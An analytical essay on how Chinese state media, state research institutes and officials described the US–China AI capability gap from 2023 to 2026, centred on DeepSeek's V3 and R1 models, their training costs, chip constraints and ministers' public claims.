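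The next edition, *中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告·2023*, came out on 19 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT. It also opens by placing China at the forefront of the world. On page 37, however, Nankai's researchers wrote that OpenAI's chatbot, which they called "ChatGPT-3", had once again made them soberly aware of the US–China gap in AI technology, and that the gap might widen as the US tightened its restrictions.

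The ChatGPT passage is franker than the model counts or Wang's answer that March, because it addresses the direction of the gap as well as its existence. But it is an academic judgement in a long report and has much less authority than a minister's. The two claims are compatible, since "forefront", like "first tier", can include a country in second place. But someone who read only the summary would have missed the ChatGPT passage.

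The researchers gave several causes:

- **Algorithms:** American companies had built up expertise over a long period. China's breakthrough papers from 2010 to 2020 were respectable in computer vision and speech recognition but weaker in algorithms and natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT.
- **Chips and basic software:** The US was ahead in GPUs, the chips that developers use to train models, and in operating systems. Leading Chinese companies could design good AI chips, but limited access to advanced manufacturing kept them from turning the designs into a commercial advantage.
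- **Talent:** An industry ministry study for 2019 and 2020 had found only 13 per cent as many algorithm researchers as employers needed.
- **Basic research:** Cooperation with American scientists was declining under the restrictions.

The Nankai researchers took their only overall score for the gap from an American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which in January 2021 gave the United States 44.6 points out of 100, China 32.0 and the European Union 23.3. Those scores predate ChatGPT by almost two years and, like ISTIC's index, rate countries. The researchers showed a better sense of the limits of counting when they discussed internet platforms. In 2020 China had 36 platform companies worth more than $10 billion, more than the US, but they noted that China was falling further behind in the companies' market value.

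*中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告（2024）*, the 2024 edition from the same institute (中国新一代人工智能发展战略研究院), uses data on 4,311 companies. The earlier 2,200 were a sample of leading firms, and the industry ministry had already counted more than 3,000 AI companies in June 2022, so the increase does not show that the industry doubled in a year.

Other state-linked writers gave similar explanations. Qi Shuo, Li Shixin and Yang Yimeng wrote in a signed journal article, *全球视野下人工智能战略布局与未来展望* (2024), that China still had gaps in core technology and basic research. All three work at a research institute of the China Association for Science and Technology, the official body for the country's scientists. They cited a survey in which 57 per cent of the top 2 per cent of AI specialists preferred to work in the United States and 12 per cent in China. They also treated a 15.4 per cent fall in the value of China's chip imports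 in 2023 as a direct sign of US restrictions on computing power. This evidence is less convincing, because the world chip market was weak that year and most chips have nothing to do with AI.

Staff at CCID's centre for future industries listed basic algorithms, open-source software frameworks and chips as weak areas in *China Electronics News* (2024), their ministry's trade newspaper, on 7 June. They also made the less familiar admission that most uses of AI in China were still small pilot projects and that the country was well behind developed countries in applying the technology. Zhou Hongyi and Dai Qionghai, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had claimed the reverse. Dai told *China Daily* that China was strong in applications but lacked innovation compared with the United States.

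The same article put China's market for large models at $2.1 billion in 2023, or 10 per cent of the world's. Within a month, two institutes under one ministry had estimated China's share at 10 per cent of the market and 36 per cent of the models. CCID's staff proposed a 2030 target of three to five globally competitive AI companies, which suggests that their goal was not a hundred more models.

None of these writers expressed the gap between the best models in months or test points. They listed causes instead, most of which involved resources that a model count leaves out. In December 2024, when DeepSeek announced V3, CAICT's *人工智能发展报告(2024 年)* (2024) described an explosion of large models around the world over the previous year. Its preface also affirmed that the scaling law still held, meaning that models improve fairly predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing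 power. If CAICT was right, the number of Chinese models mattered much less than the largest training run a Chinese company could carry out with the chips it could get.

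## State media and state institutes on DeepSeek-R1, January to July 2025

In December 2024, CAICT affirmed that models improve with scale. That same month, DeepSeek announced that V3 had matched one of OpenAI's best models after a fairly small training run, and state media covered V3 within a week. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and American technology shares fell sharply a week later. By April, researchers at CCID were telling officials that DeepSeek had opened a second path for large models, which depended less on computing power.

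### What R1 showed

V3 performed level with closed models such as GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek launches new AI model with 671 billion parameters rivaling GPT-4o* (2024). V3 worked only with text. DeepSeek trained V3 further in reasoning to make R1, and compared R1 with OpenAI's o1.

The further training relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, receives a reward if its answer is right, and becomes more likely to reason in ways that have earned rewards. DeepSeek's team therefore needed few worked solutions from people. The team later published a paper in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia, R1-Zero, a version that learned without worked solutions, scored 77.9 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, and R1, which also had some human-supervised training, scored 79.8 per cent. R1 sometimes mixed languages, was sensitive to the phrasing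 of a question, and had not improved much on some software engineering tasks.

OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek took about four months to reach roughly that level. But The New York Times' *How Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is competing with Silicon Valley giants* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had already unveiled a stronger reasoning model, o3, in December, though few people outside the company could use it yet. R1 was close to o1, which the public could use, but behind the frontier.

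### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. CCID's *deepseek大模型生态报告* (2025), which the institute's electronics researchers compiled in February, also gives the computing time as about 2.78 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. That works out at $2 per chip-hour, so the figure is in effect the rent for a single successful run of about eight weeks.

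Xinmin Weekly (2025), a magazine from Shanghai's official press group, wrote that the $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and development. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. CCID's researchers counted more than 130 engineers and scientists at DeepSeek, and wrote that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, was the only Chinese company publicly claiming to own 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The whole programme must have cost many times $5.6 million.

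CCTV's *所有人都在讨论的“DeepSeek”,究竟是啥?* (2025), published on the state broadcaster's website, ignored these distinctions. It gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1, but that was the cost of V3. It then compared that sum, which covered a single training run, with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that US companies had put into AI technology as a whole.

CCID's researchers made a better comparison by measuring both V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in chip-hours. They put Llama's training at more than 21 million hours and called this ten times V3's total. By their own figures it is about seven and a half times, which is still a large difference. Comparisons with GPT-4 are less informative because OpenAI released it 21 months before V3, and matching an existing model's performance usually costs less than reaching that level first.

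Price was the other popular measure. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster, noted that DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens (pieces of words) for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. CCID's researchers wrote that R1's running cost was dozens of times lower than o1's. The 27-fold difference in price can't show that alone, because prices also depend on how much profit each company takes.

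### Before and after the market fall

The early coverage ran in this order:

- **30 December 2024:** Cheng (2024), in *China's new AI model claims to beat competitors*, reported on V3 for *China Daily* and attributed both its test results and its cost to the company.
- **31 December:** Xinhua covered V3 in *China's AI tech charts courses beyond ChatGPT* (2024). Two days later *China Daily* ran a version as *Chinese AI tech charts course beyond ChatGPT* (2025).
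- **15 January 2025:** Science and Technology Daily (2025) gave V3 a long article. Lin Yonghua of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, already mentioned R1 in it.
- **20 January:** DeepSeek released R1. On the same day its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang. State television showed Liang there, according to a Reuters story on Fidelity's website, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.
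- **25 January:** *Global Times* reported on R1 in *Hangzhou-based tech start-up DeepSeek unnerves US with low-costs AI model* (2025).
- **27 January:** US technology shares fell. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, as Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, recounts. DeepSeek's app had by then overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.
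- **28 January:** CCTV's website published its explainer, which began with the market fall.
- **29 January:** Xinhua published an English explainer on R1 by Jin, Xiong and colleagues (2025), *Why is Chinese AI startup DeepSeek shaking up the tech world?*
- **18 February:** Huanqiu, the website of *Global Times*, posted an article about R1 from the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, *锚定AI普惠“新坐标”* (2025).

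CCTV and *People's Daily* may have mentioned the models earlier than these dates. Before the market fell, Xinhua had covered V3 and *Global Times* had covered R1. The premier's office had also shown interest in DeepSeek's founder, although Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025) names neither him nor his company. The fall in share prices therefore made a bigger story of something state media were already covering. It was not further evidence of the models' capability, because share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn.

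Xinhua became less careful about attributing performance claims as the story grew. On 31 December it wrote that V3 performed on a par with GPT-4o "according to the Hangzhou-based firm", and on 29 January it still attributed the comparison between R1 and leading models to DeepSeek. On 21 February, Xinhua (2025) stated without attribution that R1 "boasts performance on par with OpenAI-o1".

Some of the coverage had a common origin. CCTV, Xinhua and the overseas edition of *People's Daily* all reported, in nearly the same sentence, that R1 achieved its breakthrough through "pure deep learning" that let reasoning emerge spontaneously. Deep learning is the general method behind all modern language models, including ChatGPT. R1 was distinctive for its heavy use of reinforcement learning. Since all three outlets made the same mistake, they are unlikely to have checked the claim separately.

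### Praise from abroad

The first reports relied heavily on foreign commentators. To assess V3, Xinhua quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. The explainer of 29 January quoted Karpathy again, along with the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the investor Marc Andreessen, Morgan Stanley, Microsoft's chief executive and Meta's chief AI scientist. Liang was the only Chinese person it quoted, though it also included R1's answer about the company's name.

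*Global Times* based its report mainly on *Nature*, CNBC, *The New York Times*, a researcher at Nvidia and an anonymous post about panic at Meta. It also cited two Chinese commentators, one of whom, Li Baiyang of Nanjing University, said DeepSeek proved that US chip restrictions had been ineffective. But DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market in response to those restrictions. V3 is good evidence that a skilled team can do a lot with limited American chips, but we can infer little from it about how far DeepSeek would have got with better chips or with none.

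Foreign praise was useful to state media because it was harder to dismiss as Chinese propaganda. The praise was also genuine. Karpathy called V3 "frontier-grade", and DeepSeek had published enough for specialists to judge its methods. But state media quoted foreign coverage selectively. *Global Times* repeated the points in *The New York Times* that DeepSeek had used fewer high-end chips and that China could become central to AI. It left out the passage about o3, in which the newspaper wrote that US companies "continue to advance the state of the art".

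China News Service, a state news agency, used an even weaker source, DeepSeek itself (apparently the chatbot). Wei (2025), in *人气超ChatGPT的“东方力量”,DeepSeek强在哪?*, cited *The New York Times*, OpenAI's chief executive and Donald Trump, and then relayed DeepSeek's answer about its own strengths. The answer included video analysis and speech recognition, which neither V3 nor R1 could do.

*DeepSeek Insights Featured In New York Times, Reuters*, by Graphika, a US company that studies online influence campaigns, describes how Chinese state, state-linked and pro-China accounts promoted the story online. They presented R1's low cost and performance as a threat to American dominance. Yuyuan Tantian described the story's spread differently, saying that technology workers and independent writers were discussing DeepSeek on social media five days before news outlets took it up. Both descriptions can be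 right, since the accounts Graphika studied could have amplified existing enthusiasm.

### A gap that shrank by "nearly 75 per cent"

Most of these reports compared one Chinese model with one American model. Yuyuan Tantian's *为何DeepSeek引发美国恐慌* (2025), published the day after the market fall, cited figures on the overall trend from the China Academy of Industrial Internet, another institute under the industry ministry. According to those figures, the capability gap between Chinese and foreign large models had narrowed by nearly 75 per cent between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025.

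The article gives the estimate without naming the tests, the models or the size of the gap at the start. A 75 per cent narrowing could mean a fall from 40 points to 10 or from 4 points to 1. Saturation could account for much of the change, as it did for the invented countries Arden and Belmar. The figure appeared only four weeks into the first quarter of 2025, so R1 had little time to influence it.

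Yuyuan Tantian described DeepSeek's success as one result of the steady progress of Chinese models, which fits a trend that began in 2023. It did not credit the company alone for the narrowing gap. It also reported that China had invested $5.5 billion in AI, less than an eleventh of the American total of $64.1 billion. The account took this as room for China to grow, though a reader could equally take it as a warning about how long Chinese companies could keep up.

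A feature in the overseas edition of *People's Daily* was vaguer. It quoted Liu Zhiyuan, chief scientist of the Chinese AI company ModelBest, as saying that the gap with the United States was narrowing, but he gave no figure.

When DeepSeek updated V3 in late March, Liu opened a *Global Times* article, *外界热议DeepSeek低调“上新”*, by saying that the new version had matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at coding. A few lines later, the article gave DeepSeek's more modest reply to the newspaper, that the new version was close to Claude 3.7.

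### CCID's February report

CCID's researchers faced a harder question than the newspapers did, because officials needed to know whether to keep paying for computing centres. Their report contradicts itself on this. They first wrote that DeepSeek had broken the traditional belief in the supremacy of computing power. A few lines later they wrote that R1 directly confirmed the scaling law, which they summed up as "compute is performance" (算力即性能). They added that this gave chipmakers a clear reason to expect more demand.

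The two statements are compatible. Better methods let a developer get more out of each chip, and more chips still produce a better model. Suppose a model's quality depends on the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. One country, Arden, has ten chips and another, Belmar, has one, but Belmar's methods are ten times as efficient, so their models are equally good. If Belmar publishes its methods and Arden adopts them, Arden is again ahead by a factor of ten, although both countries have better models than they had with the older methods.

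DeepSeek published its methods in technical reports, and in late February it released five of its code libraries. An advantage in efficiency can therefore shrink quickly, whereas chips take years and a great deal of money to accumulate. CCID's researchers did not work through this argument in their account of R1.

The report is more a compilation than an assessment, with biographies of DeepSeek's staff, lists of companies that had adopted its models and articles by other people. It cites the American AI researcher Andrew Ng for the view that China was catching up in generative AI and that scaling up was not the only way to make progress. The technical part is unreliable in places. It expands MLA, one of V3's main techniques, as "multi-layer attention" and describes it as merging neighbouring layers of the model. MLA stands for multi-head latent attention, and it compresses data within each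 layer. Science and Technology Daily had printed the correct name in January.

Some of the borrowed articles still criticised China's own institutions. One asked why breakthroughs like DeepSeek's rarely came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's largest research organisation, and another why DeepSeek had not emerged in Zhangjiang, Shanghai's flagship technology park. These questions appeared alongside the boast that DeepSeek had used "East Asian magic" to break a Western monopoly.

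### The memo of 1 April

*开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”* (2025) is another CCID memo, by Wang Lingtai, Huang Wenhong and Zhong Xinlong, though China's Ministry of Commerce hosts it on its website. Zhong was also lead author on the 2023 study that counted 130 Chinese models and warned of duplication. The memo offers advice to government, and there is no sign that any ministry adopted it as policy.

The three credited DeepSeek with these "firsts":

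- **Technology:** It had opened a second path for improving large models. R1 proved that reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning, so developers with limited computing power could build models that were "small and beautiful" (小而美).
- **Use:** It was the first open-source model to set off a nationwide craze for AI, and it had joined the world's top models.
- **Ecosystem:** It had brought open-source AI to its "Android moment". Chipmakers, cloud providers and phone companies were adapting their products to DeepSeek, much as phone makers had once gathered around Google's free operating system.

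The first path CCID described was the scaling law. CCID argued that it had encouraged a belief that resources decide everything (唯资源论), so that whoever had the most computing power and data would control large models and everyone else would face a rising cost of entry. It gave the $500 billion American Stargate project as an example. According to Xinhua's explainer of 29 January, Morgan Stanley had already described DeepSeek's approach as an "alternative path", so the idea was circulating on Wall Street before CCID's memo.

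R1 has 671 billion parameters, so "small" is an odd description. The evidence that it ranks among the top models is even weaker. Wang, Huang and Zhong cited 16 million downloads in 18 days, 30 million daily users, coverage in CNBC and *The New York Times*, a remark by Trump and compliments from foreign scientists. They gave no benchmark score, so nothing they cited measures the gap between R1 and o1, let alone o3.

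The memo also applied its standard of openness unevenly. It began with the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires developers of open-source AI models to disclose the code, the parameters and the sources of the training data, and it faulted Meta's Llama 3 for falling short. It then praised DeepSeek for following open-source principles, citing code, weights, technical papers and a permissive licence, but did not mention DeepSeek's training data.

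### Which part of the assessment changed

| Text | Distance from US models | Role of computing power | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, 31 December 2024 | V3 on a par with GPT-4o, according to DeepSeek | Far less is enough | Cheaper, more versatile services |
| Science and Technology Daily, 15 January 2025 | No overall estimate | Still necessary, but money is not everything | Wider use of specialised models |
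| Yuyuan Tantian, 28 January | Narrowed by nearly 75 per cent since late 2023 | Not the only road | More choice, less monopoly |
| CCID, February | R1 close to o1 | Both dethroned and confirmed | Mixed |
| *People's Daily* overseas edition, 18 February | "Narrowing" | No longer a matter of piling it up | AI as an everyday product |
| CCID memo, 1 April | R1 among the top models | A second path needs less of it | Cheap AI for everyone |

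Estimates of the gap did shrink, and R1 was a good reason for that. In 2023 Chinese businesspeople had talked of a gap of one or two years, and now a Chinese company had come close to o1 within months of its release. Yet no state outlet in the table expressed the remaining gap in months. The 75 per cent figure was the only attempt at an overall measurement until April, when officials got a better-documented one from Stanford's AI Index.

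Explanations of the gap changed more. In 2023 and 2024, state-linked writers had listed chips among the main causes of China's lag. After V3 and R1, several of them argued that clever methods could make up for a shortage of chips. In *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, published in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Wu (2025) wrote that low-cost training had broken the blockade on high-end computing power. Wu, who works at the academy's software institute, called the approach "using software to make up for hardware" (以软补硬), conceding that the hardware was still weaker. The *People's Daily* article likewise credited DeepSeek with ending the industry's dependence on piling up computing power (堆算力), but also called computing power the foundation of Chinese models.

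Some official outlets resisted the stronger version of this argument from the start. Science and Technology Daily wrote on 15 January that "burning money" was not the industry's only logic, but warned that computing power remained important despite the savings. It quoted the antivirus entrepreneur Zhou Hongyi, who praised V3 but thought companies still had to stockpile chips because reasoning models and video generators use so much computing power when they run. Lin Yonghua said that the scaling law now extended to the later stages of training. The newspaper also reported that industry insiders thought V3 needed to handle longer texts and more than one medium.

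Jiang Haofeng in Xinmin Weekly went further in February, calling computing power "still the core driving force". Four American technology companies planned to spend more than $320 billion in 2025, up from $246 billion the year before. Jiang quoted Anjney Midha, a partner at the US investment firm a16z, who expected companies to respond to a tenfold gain in efficiency by doing more with the same chips rather than buying fewer. Midha's view fit American behaviour better than the idea that DeepSeek had made large clusters pointless.

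In December, before R1 was released, Xinhua wrote that "merely catching up to ChatGPT is no longer the goal", and that Chinese companies now wanted to offer cheaper and more versatile services. Wang, Huang and Zhong gave policy advice along these lines in their April memo. They recommended that companies build specialised models on open-source ones, that schools and universities teach people how to use AI, and that Chinese firms sell their products abroad together. They also called for stronger core technology, but they proposed no larger training run and no date for overtaking the United States. Their programme is sensible for a country with many factories and few advanced chips. It also makes the capability gap less embarrassing, because a country can succeed at making AI cheap and widely used even with the second-best model. Xi Jinping was less relaxed about the gap when he told the Politburo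 later that month to face up to the shortcomings that remained.

DeepSeek had not changed its own goal. Liang told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company was still aiming for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable tasks. In January 2025, Global Times reported that DeepSeek had told users it offered no custom deployment services and would concentrate on developing more advanced models.

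## Party leaders and ministries after DeepSeek

On 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China's overall strength in AI had leapt forward but that weaknesses remained in basic theory and core technologies. The official account of the meeting does not mention DeepSeek. Other officials had praised the company at the National People's Congress in March, and a year later two ministers claimed that China's open-source models ranked first. State media often compared the best Chinese model with the best American one, but the officials did not do so in these statements.

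### Xi at the Politburo

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, where an outside expert lectures and Xi then gives his views. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the only earlier session on AI was in October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the 20th session. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, counts Xi's remarks there among his very few direct statements on AI.

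Xinhua published the official summary the next day, and CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* gives it in Chinese and English. Xi's assessment takes up three sentences:

- The Party's planning had brought a "comprehensive and systematic leap" (整体性、系统性跃升) in China's overall strength in AI.
- There were still "shortcomings and weaknesses" (短板弱项) in areas such as basic theory and key core technologies.
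- China must "face up to the gaps" and redouble its efforts (正视差距、加倍努力).

Xi then named high-end chips and basic software as core technologies to master. He listed China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market. The summary does not list language models as a weakness or an advantage, and it mentions no company, foreign country or test.

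Xi's sentence about weaknesses is a vague assessment, but it would be false if China already made the world's best AI chips. "Face up to the gaps" is an instruction that assumes gaps exist without indicating their size, and a leader could repeat it every year regardless of the country's progress. Xi's choice of weaknesses is more informative, because he could have told officials to work harder without naming specific areas.

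The English versions of this passage differ. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) tones down the "leap" to an "advancement" but keeps the weaknesses. CSET's translation omits the sentence on weaknesses, leaving the later call to face "disparities" unexplained, although its introduction mentions the need for better chips and software. Reuters' *Xi calls for AI self-reliance amid tariff war with United States* (2025) presented the remarks as underlining the urgency of closing the technology gap with the United States. That is a reasonable guess at what Xi had in mind, since the best AI chips are American designs, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Xi had admitted a gap in models.

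Xi had good reason to worry about chips that month. The Trump administration had just required licences for exports of Nvidia's H20, the most advanced AI chip the company could still sell to Chinese customers, and intended to refuse most applications. According to MERICS, Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in China in 2024, while Huawei, its main Chinese rival, sold 200,000 AI chips. MERICS also reports that DeepSeek considered Huawei's most advanced AI chip inadequate for training models.

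The director of Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, had combined praise and warning before Xi did. In a signed *People's Daily* article of 24 February, reposted by the technology site Laoyaoba, he wrote that Chinese AI as a whole had entered the world's first tier but faced considerable challenges in theory, computing power and talent. He also praised DeepSeek's openness and low training costs, so he evidently did not think DeepSeek had solved these problems.

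### Praise for DeepSeek at the 2025 congress

Yao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *AI in spotlight at China's "two sessions"*, called DeepSeek and AI the buzzwords of that year's National People's Congress. Officials tended to credit the company with a success in their own field:

- **Lou Qinjian**, the session's spokesman, said on 4 March that DeepSeek and similar companies showed that an innovative, open and sharing approach was the right choice, as Fan (2025), in *DeepSeek's success proves China's innovative, open, sharing approach*, reported. In Global Times' *Rise of DeepSeek, other companies demonstrates innovation and inclusivity* (2025), he also said that DeepSeek's open-source approach had contributed "Chinese wisdom" to the world.
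- **Huai Jinpeng**, the education minister, said on 5 March that DeepSeek and robotics represented China's achievements in training talent and in innovation, according to CGTN's *Chinese education minister highlights tech progress, sees opportunities for reform* (2025).
- **Wu Qing**, the head of the securities regulator, said on 6 March that DeepSeek had shaken the AI industry, given the world a new understanding of China's capacity for innovation and led investors to revalue Chinese assets. Xinmin Evening News (2025), a Shanghai daily, carried his remarks.

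None of the three officials said in these reports how R1 compared with an American model. Wu came closest, but he was describing how foreigners and investors saw China, and he was responsible for share prices rather than the capability of language models.

The government's annual work report to the congress was equally general. In it, the State Council noted "new results" in integrated circuits, AI and quantum technology, and promised to support the wide use of large models.

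The planning commission, which sets economic policy across ministries, responded with a state venture capital fund, which its head, Zheng Shanjie, announced on 6 March. Gan and Liu, in *China announces high-tech fund to grow AI, emerging industries*, reported for CNN that he expected the fund to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI and other fields, including quantum technology and hydrogen storage. Four American technology companies planned to spend more than twice that in 2025 alone. The commission evidently thought that young technology companies needed more capital, even after DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention on a fairly small budget.

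### Counts and plans, July to October 2025

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July by proposing a global AI cooperation organisation. State media took a more competitive message from the event. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reported that China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, or 40 per cent. A year earlier, CAICT had counted about 478 Chinese models and put the United States first. The China Daily headline presented China's lead in the number of models as a lead in "AI development", although the article's own figures gave China only about 15 per cent of the world's AI companies and 26 per cent of its AI unicorns (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion).

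On 1 August, Xinhua's *China's AI firms roll out DeepSeek rivals in open-source drive* (2025) described the latest Chinese models as "rivaling or even surpassing global top competitors". In its "AI Plus" opinions from the same month, the State Council instead called for combining AI with every part of the economy and society, especially science, industry, people's livelihoods and governance. The stated aim was a new kind of "intelligent economy and intelligent society", which does not require China to have the world's strongest model.

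In October, the Party's Central Committee issued its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Yin Hejun, who had succeeded Wang Zhigang as science minister, explained them at a press conference on 24 October. Xinhua's *Chinese sci-tech minister outlines innovation plans for 2026-2030 period* (2025) lists original innovation and breakthroughs in core technologies first among their plans for science. On AI, Yin said that China had produced "internationally influential" innovations in large models and humanoid robots. He also promised work on new model algorithms and high-end computing chips, according to *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies* (Li, 2025).

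The phrase "internationally influential" is modest and clearly fit DeepSeek. Yin's mention of algorithms matters more, because the ministry would have had little reason to list new algorithms alongside chips if it had concluded from DeepSeek that only chips still held China back. But a ministry that funds research will always want more of it, so the remark does not prove that Yin thought Chinese models were behind.

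The plan covers the use of computing power as well as its supply. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* explains that local governments had raced to build data centres, often without considering local demand or the electricity supply, and that the plan gives the central government more control over where new ones go. This suggests that export controls are not the only constraint on China, because chips in badly placed data centres contribute little to frontier models. The plan also promotes public cloud services, through which organisations rent computing power. DigiChina cites CAICT figures that put the rate of cloud use at about 28 per cent in China and roughly 60 per cent in the United States. These figures compare how organisations obtain computing power, not how good their models are.

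### "Leading the world", March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Yin spoke at the ministers' corridor, where Wang had conceded three years earlier that China had not reached OpenAI's level. According to Huanqiu, Yin said that China's open-source large models were leading the world (领跑全球) and that there had been new breakthroughs in chips. "Leading" (领跑) is the highest of the three official stages, and Yin applied it to models but not to chips.

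Yin's claim about open-source models was well founded. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard that Meinhardt and colleagues had examined in December 2025, many Chinese open-weight models beat the best American open-weight model, though closed American models were still slightly ahead. Yin did not mention the American lead at the frontier, but his claim was compatible with it.

At the same event, Li Lecheng, the industry minister, said that Chinese open-source models had ranked first in the world for downloads over the past year, and that more than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025. Zhang Yuzhuo, who oversees the companies owned by the central government, said that foreign AI development had run into a shortage of electricity, while China had plenty. All three officials chose comparisons that favoured China and had reasonable grounds for them.

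The ministry's own newspaper instead presented Yin's remarks that day as a call for more original research and for breakthroughs in fields such as AI and quantum technology (Lu, 2026, *Science Minister Highlights Innovation Cultivation for Next 5 Yrs*). The planning commission again talked about investment. MNI's *China's 2026 GDP Growth Likely CNY6 Trillion* (2026) reported that Zheng expected new government-led investment to exceed 7 trillion yuan, with priorities including AI, transport and medical care.

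### Miao Wei's comparison with the United States

The most detailed comparison came from Miao Wei, a former minister of industry and information technology who has left government and is now a senior member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference. He made it in a long signed article published on the theory page of *People's Daily* on 11 March 2026. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily gives the article in Chinese and English in its issue *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). Miao's past office and the place of publication give his article more weight than an ordinary opinion piece, but he was not announcing a finding of his old ministry.

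Miao wrote that China and the United States were "both in globally leading positions" (同处全球领先地位) in their AI achievements. He saw China's particular strength as going "from 1 to N", or taking something that already works and using it on a large scale. "Globally leading positions" suggests parity but, much like "first tier", allows for one country to be ahead of the other. It also covers AI development in general, including its use in industry, so it does not mean that the two countries' best models were equally capable.

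On models, Miao claimed that China had caught up and overtaken (赶超) through open source. His evidence was DeepSeek's efficient engineering, the leading positions of Chinese companies on rankings of open-source models, and the large community of developers who build on them. He acknowledged that companies such as Google had done pioneering work in generative AI, but criticised the big American firms for keeping their models closed. Rankings of open-source models leave out those closed models, which were also the strongest, so his evidence supports Yin's narrower claim better than his own.

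He was franker about hardware. Nvidia and other leading American companies "still firmly control" the upstream end of the industry, he wrote, especially advanced chips and development tools. He argued that China had made up for the weakness of its individual chips by linking very large numbers of them into clusters. This can work, and MERICS describes Chinese server systems that rival Nvidia's in performance but need far more chips and power. China has the power, but clustering worsens its shortage of chips, because Chinese designers compete for the same limited production capacity at SMIC, the country's most advanced contract chipmaker.

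Miao also compared American and Chinese spending to argue for new ways of financing AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced plans to invest about $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Leading Chinese AI companies had generally spent around 100 billion yuan each in 2025, or about $14 billion, and the national AI industry investment fund totaled 60 billion yuan. The years differ and not all the American money is for AI, but a gap of more than ten to one per company is too large for those differences to explain. Zhou Hongyi's 2023 estimates also served a policy proposal, but readers can check Miao's figures.

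Miao's article shows how an experienced official reads Xi's April speech. Miao quoted the sentence about the "comprehensive and systematic leap" to introduce China's achievements. He quoted the call to "face up to the gaps" to introduce his advice on bringing AI into industry, treating it as an instruction to act. In the speech, a sentence about weaknesses came between these two passages, and Miao quoted it with neither.

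### Confidence in models, worry about chips

The table sorts the main statements by the kind of comparison each one makes.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | Lou Qinjian, congress spokesman | DeepSeek shows the value of openness | Avoided |
| 6 March 2025 | Wu Qing, securities regulator | DeepSeek changed the world's view of Chinese innovation | Avoided |
| 25 April 2025 | Xi Jinping, Politburo | Overall strength has leapt; basic theory and core technologies are weak | Lag admitted, but in no named country's terms and not in models |
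| August 2025 | State Council, "AI Plus" | Use AI throughout the economy | Avoided |
| 24 October 2025 | Yin Hejun, MOST | Models are influential; algorithms and chips need work | Avoided |
| 5 March 2026 | Yin Hejun, MOST | Open-source models lead the world | Lead claimed, for open models only |
| 5 March 2026 | Li Lecheng, MIIT | Downloads of open-source models rank first | Lead claimed, in use |
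| 11 March 2026 | Miao Wei, former minister | China and the US both lead; Nvidia controls the upstream | Parity suggested overall; lag admitted in chips |

None of these speakers said that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was narrowing, although that was the usual claim in the press. An official who says this admits that the gap exists and invites the question of how wide it is. An official can claim a lead in open-source models without inviting that question.

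Officials did become more confident about Chinese models. In 2023 Wang doubted whether China could match OpenAI, and by 2026 his successor, Yin, was claiming a world lead in one important category, open-source models. DeepSeek probably contributed to this change by making open-source models an obvious achievement for a Chinese minister to boast about. But in March 2025, when excitement about R1 was at its height, Lou, Huai and Wu made no claim to lead. Yin made his a year later, after Alibaba and other Chinese companies had also released strong open models. A year of competition among several companies explains that claim better than R1 alone.

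The worry about chips is much older. According to MERICS, the state set up its main chip industry fund in 2014, invested 139 billion yuan and then 204 billion through it, and announced a third phase of 340 billion in 2024, months before R1. Models received much less direct support. After R1, several state-linked writers argued that clever software could make up for weak hardware, but in April 2025 Xi instead told officials to master the hardware.

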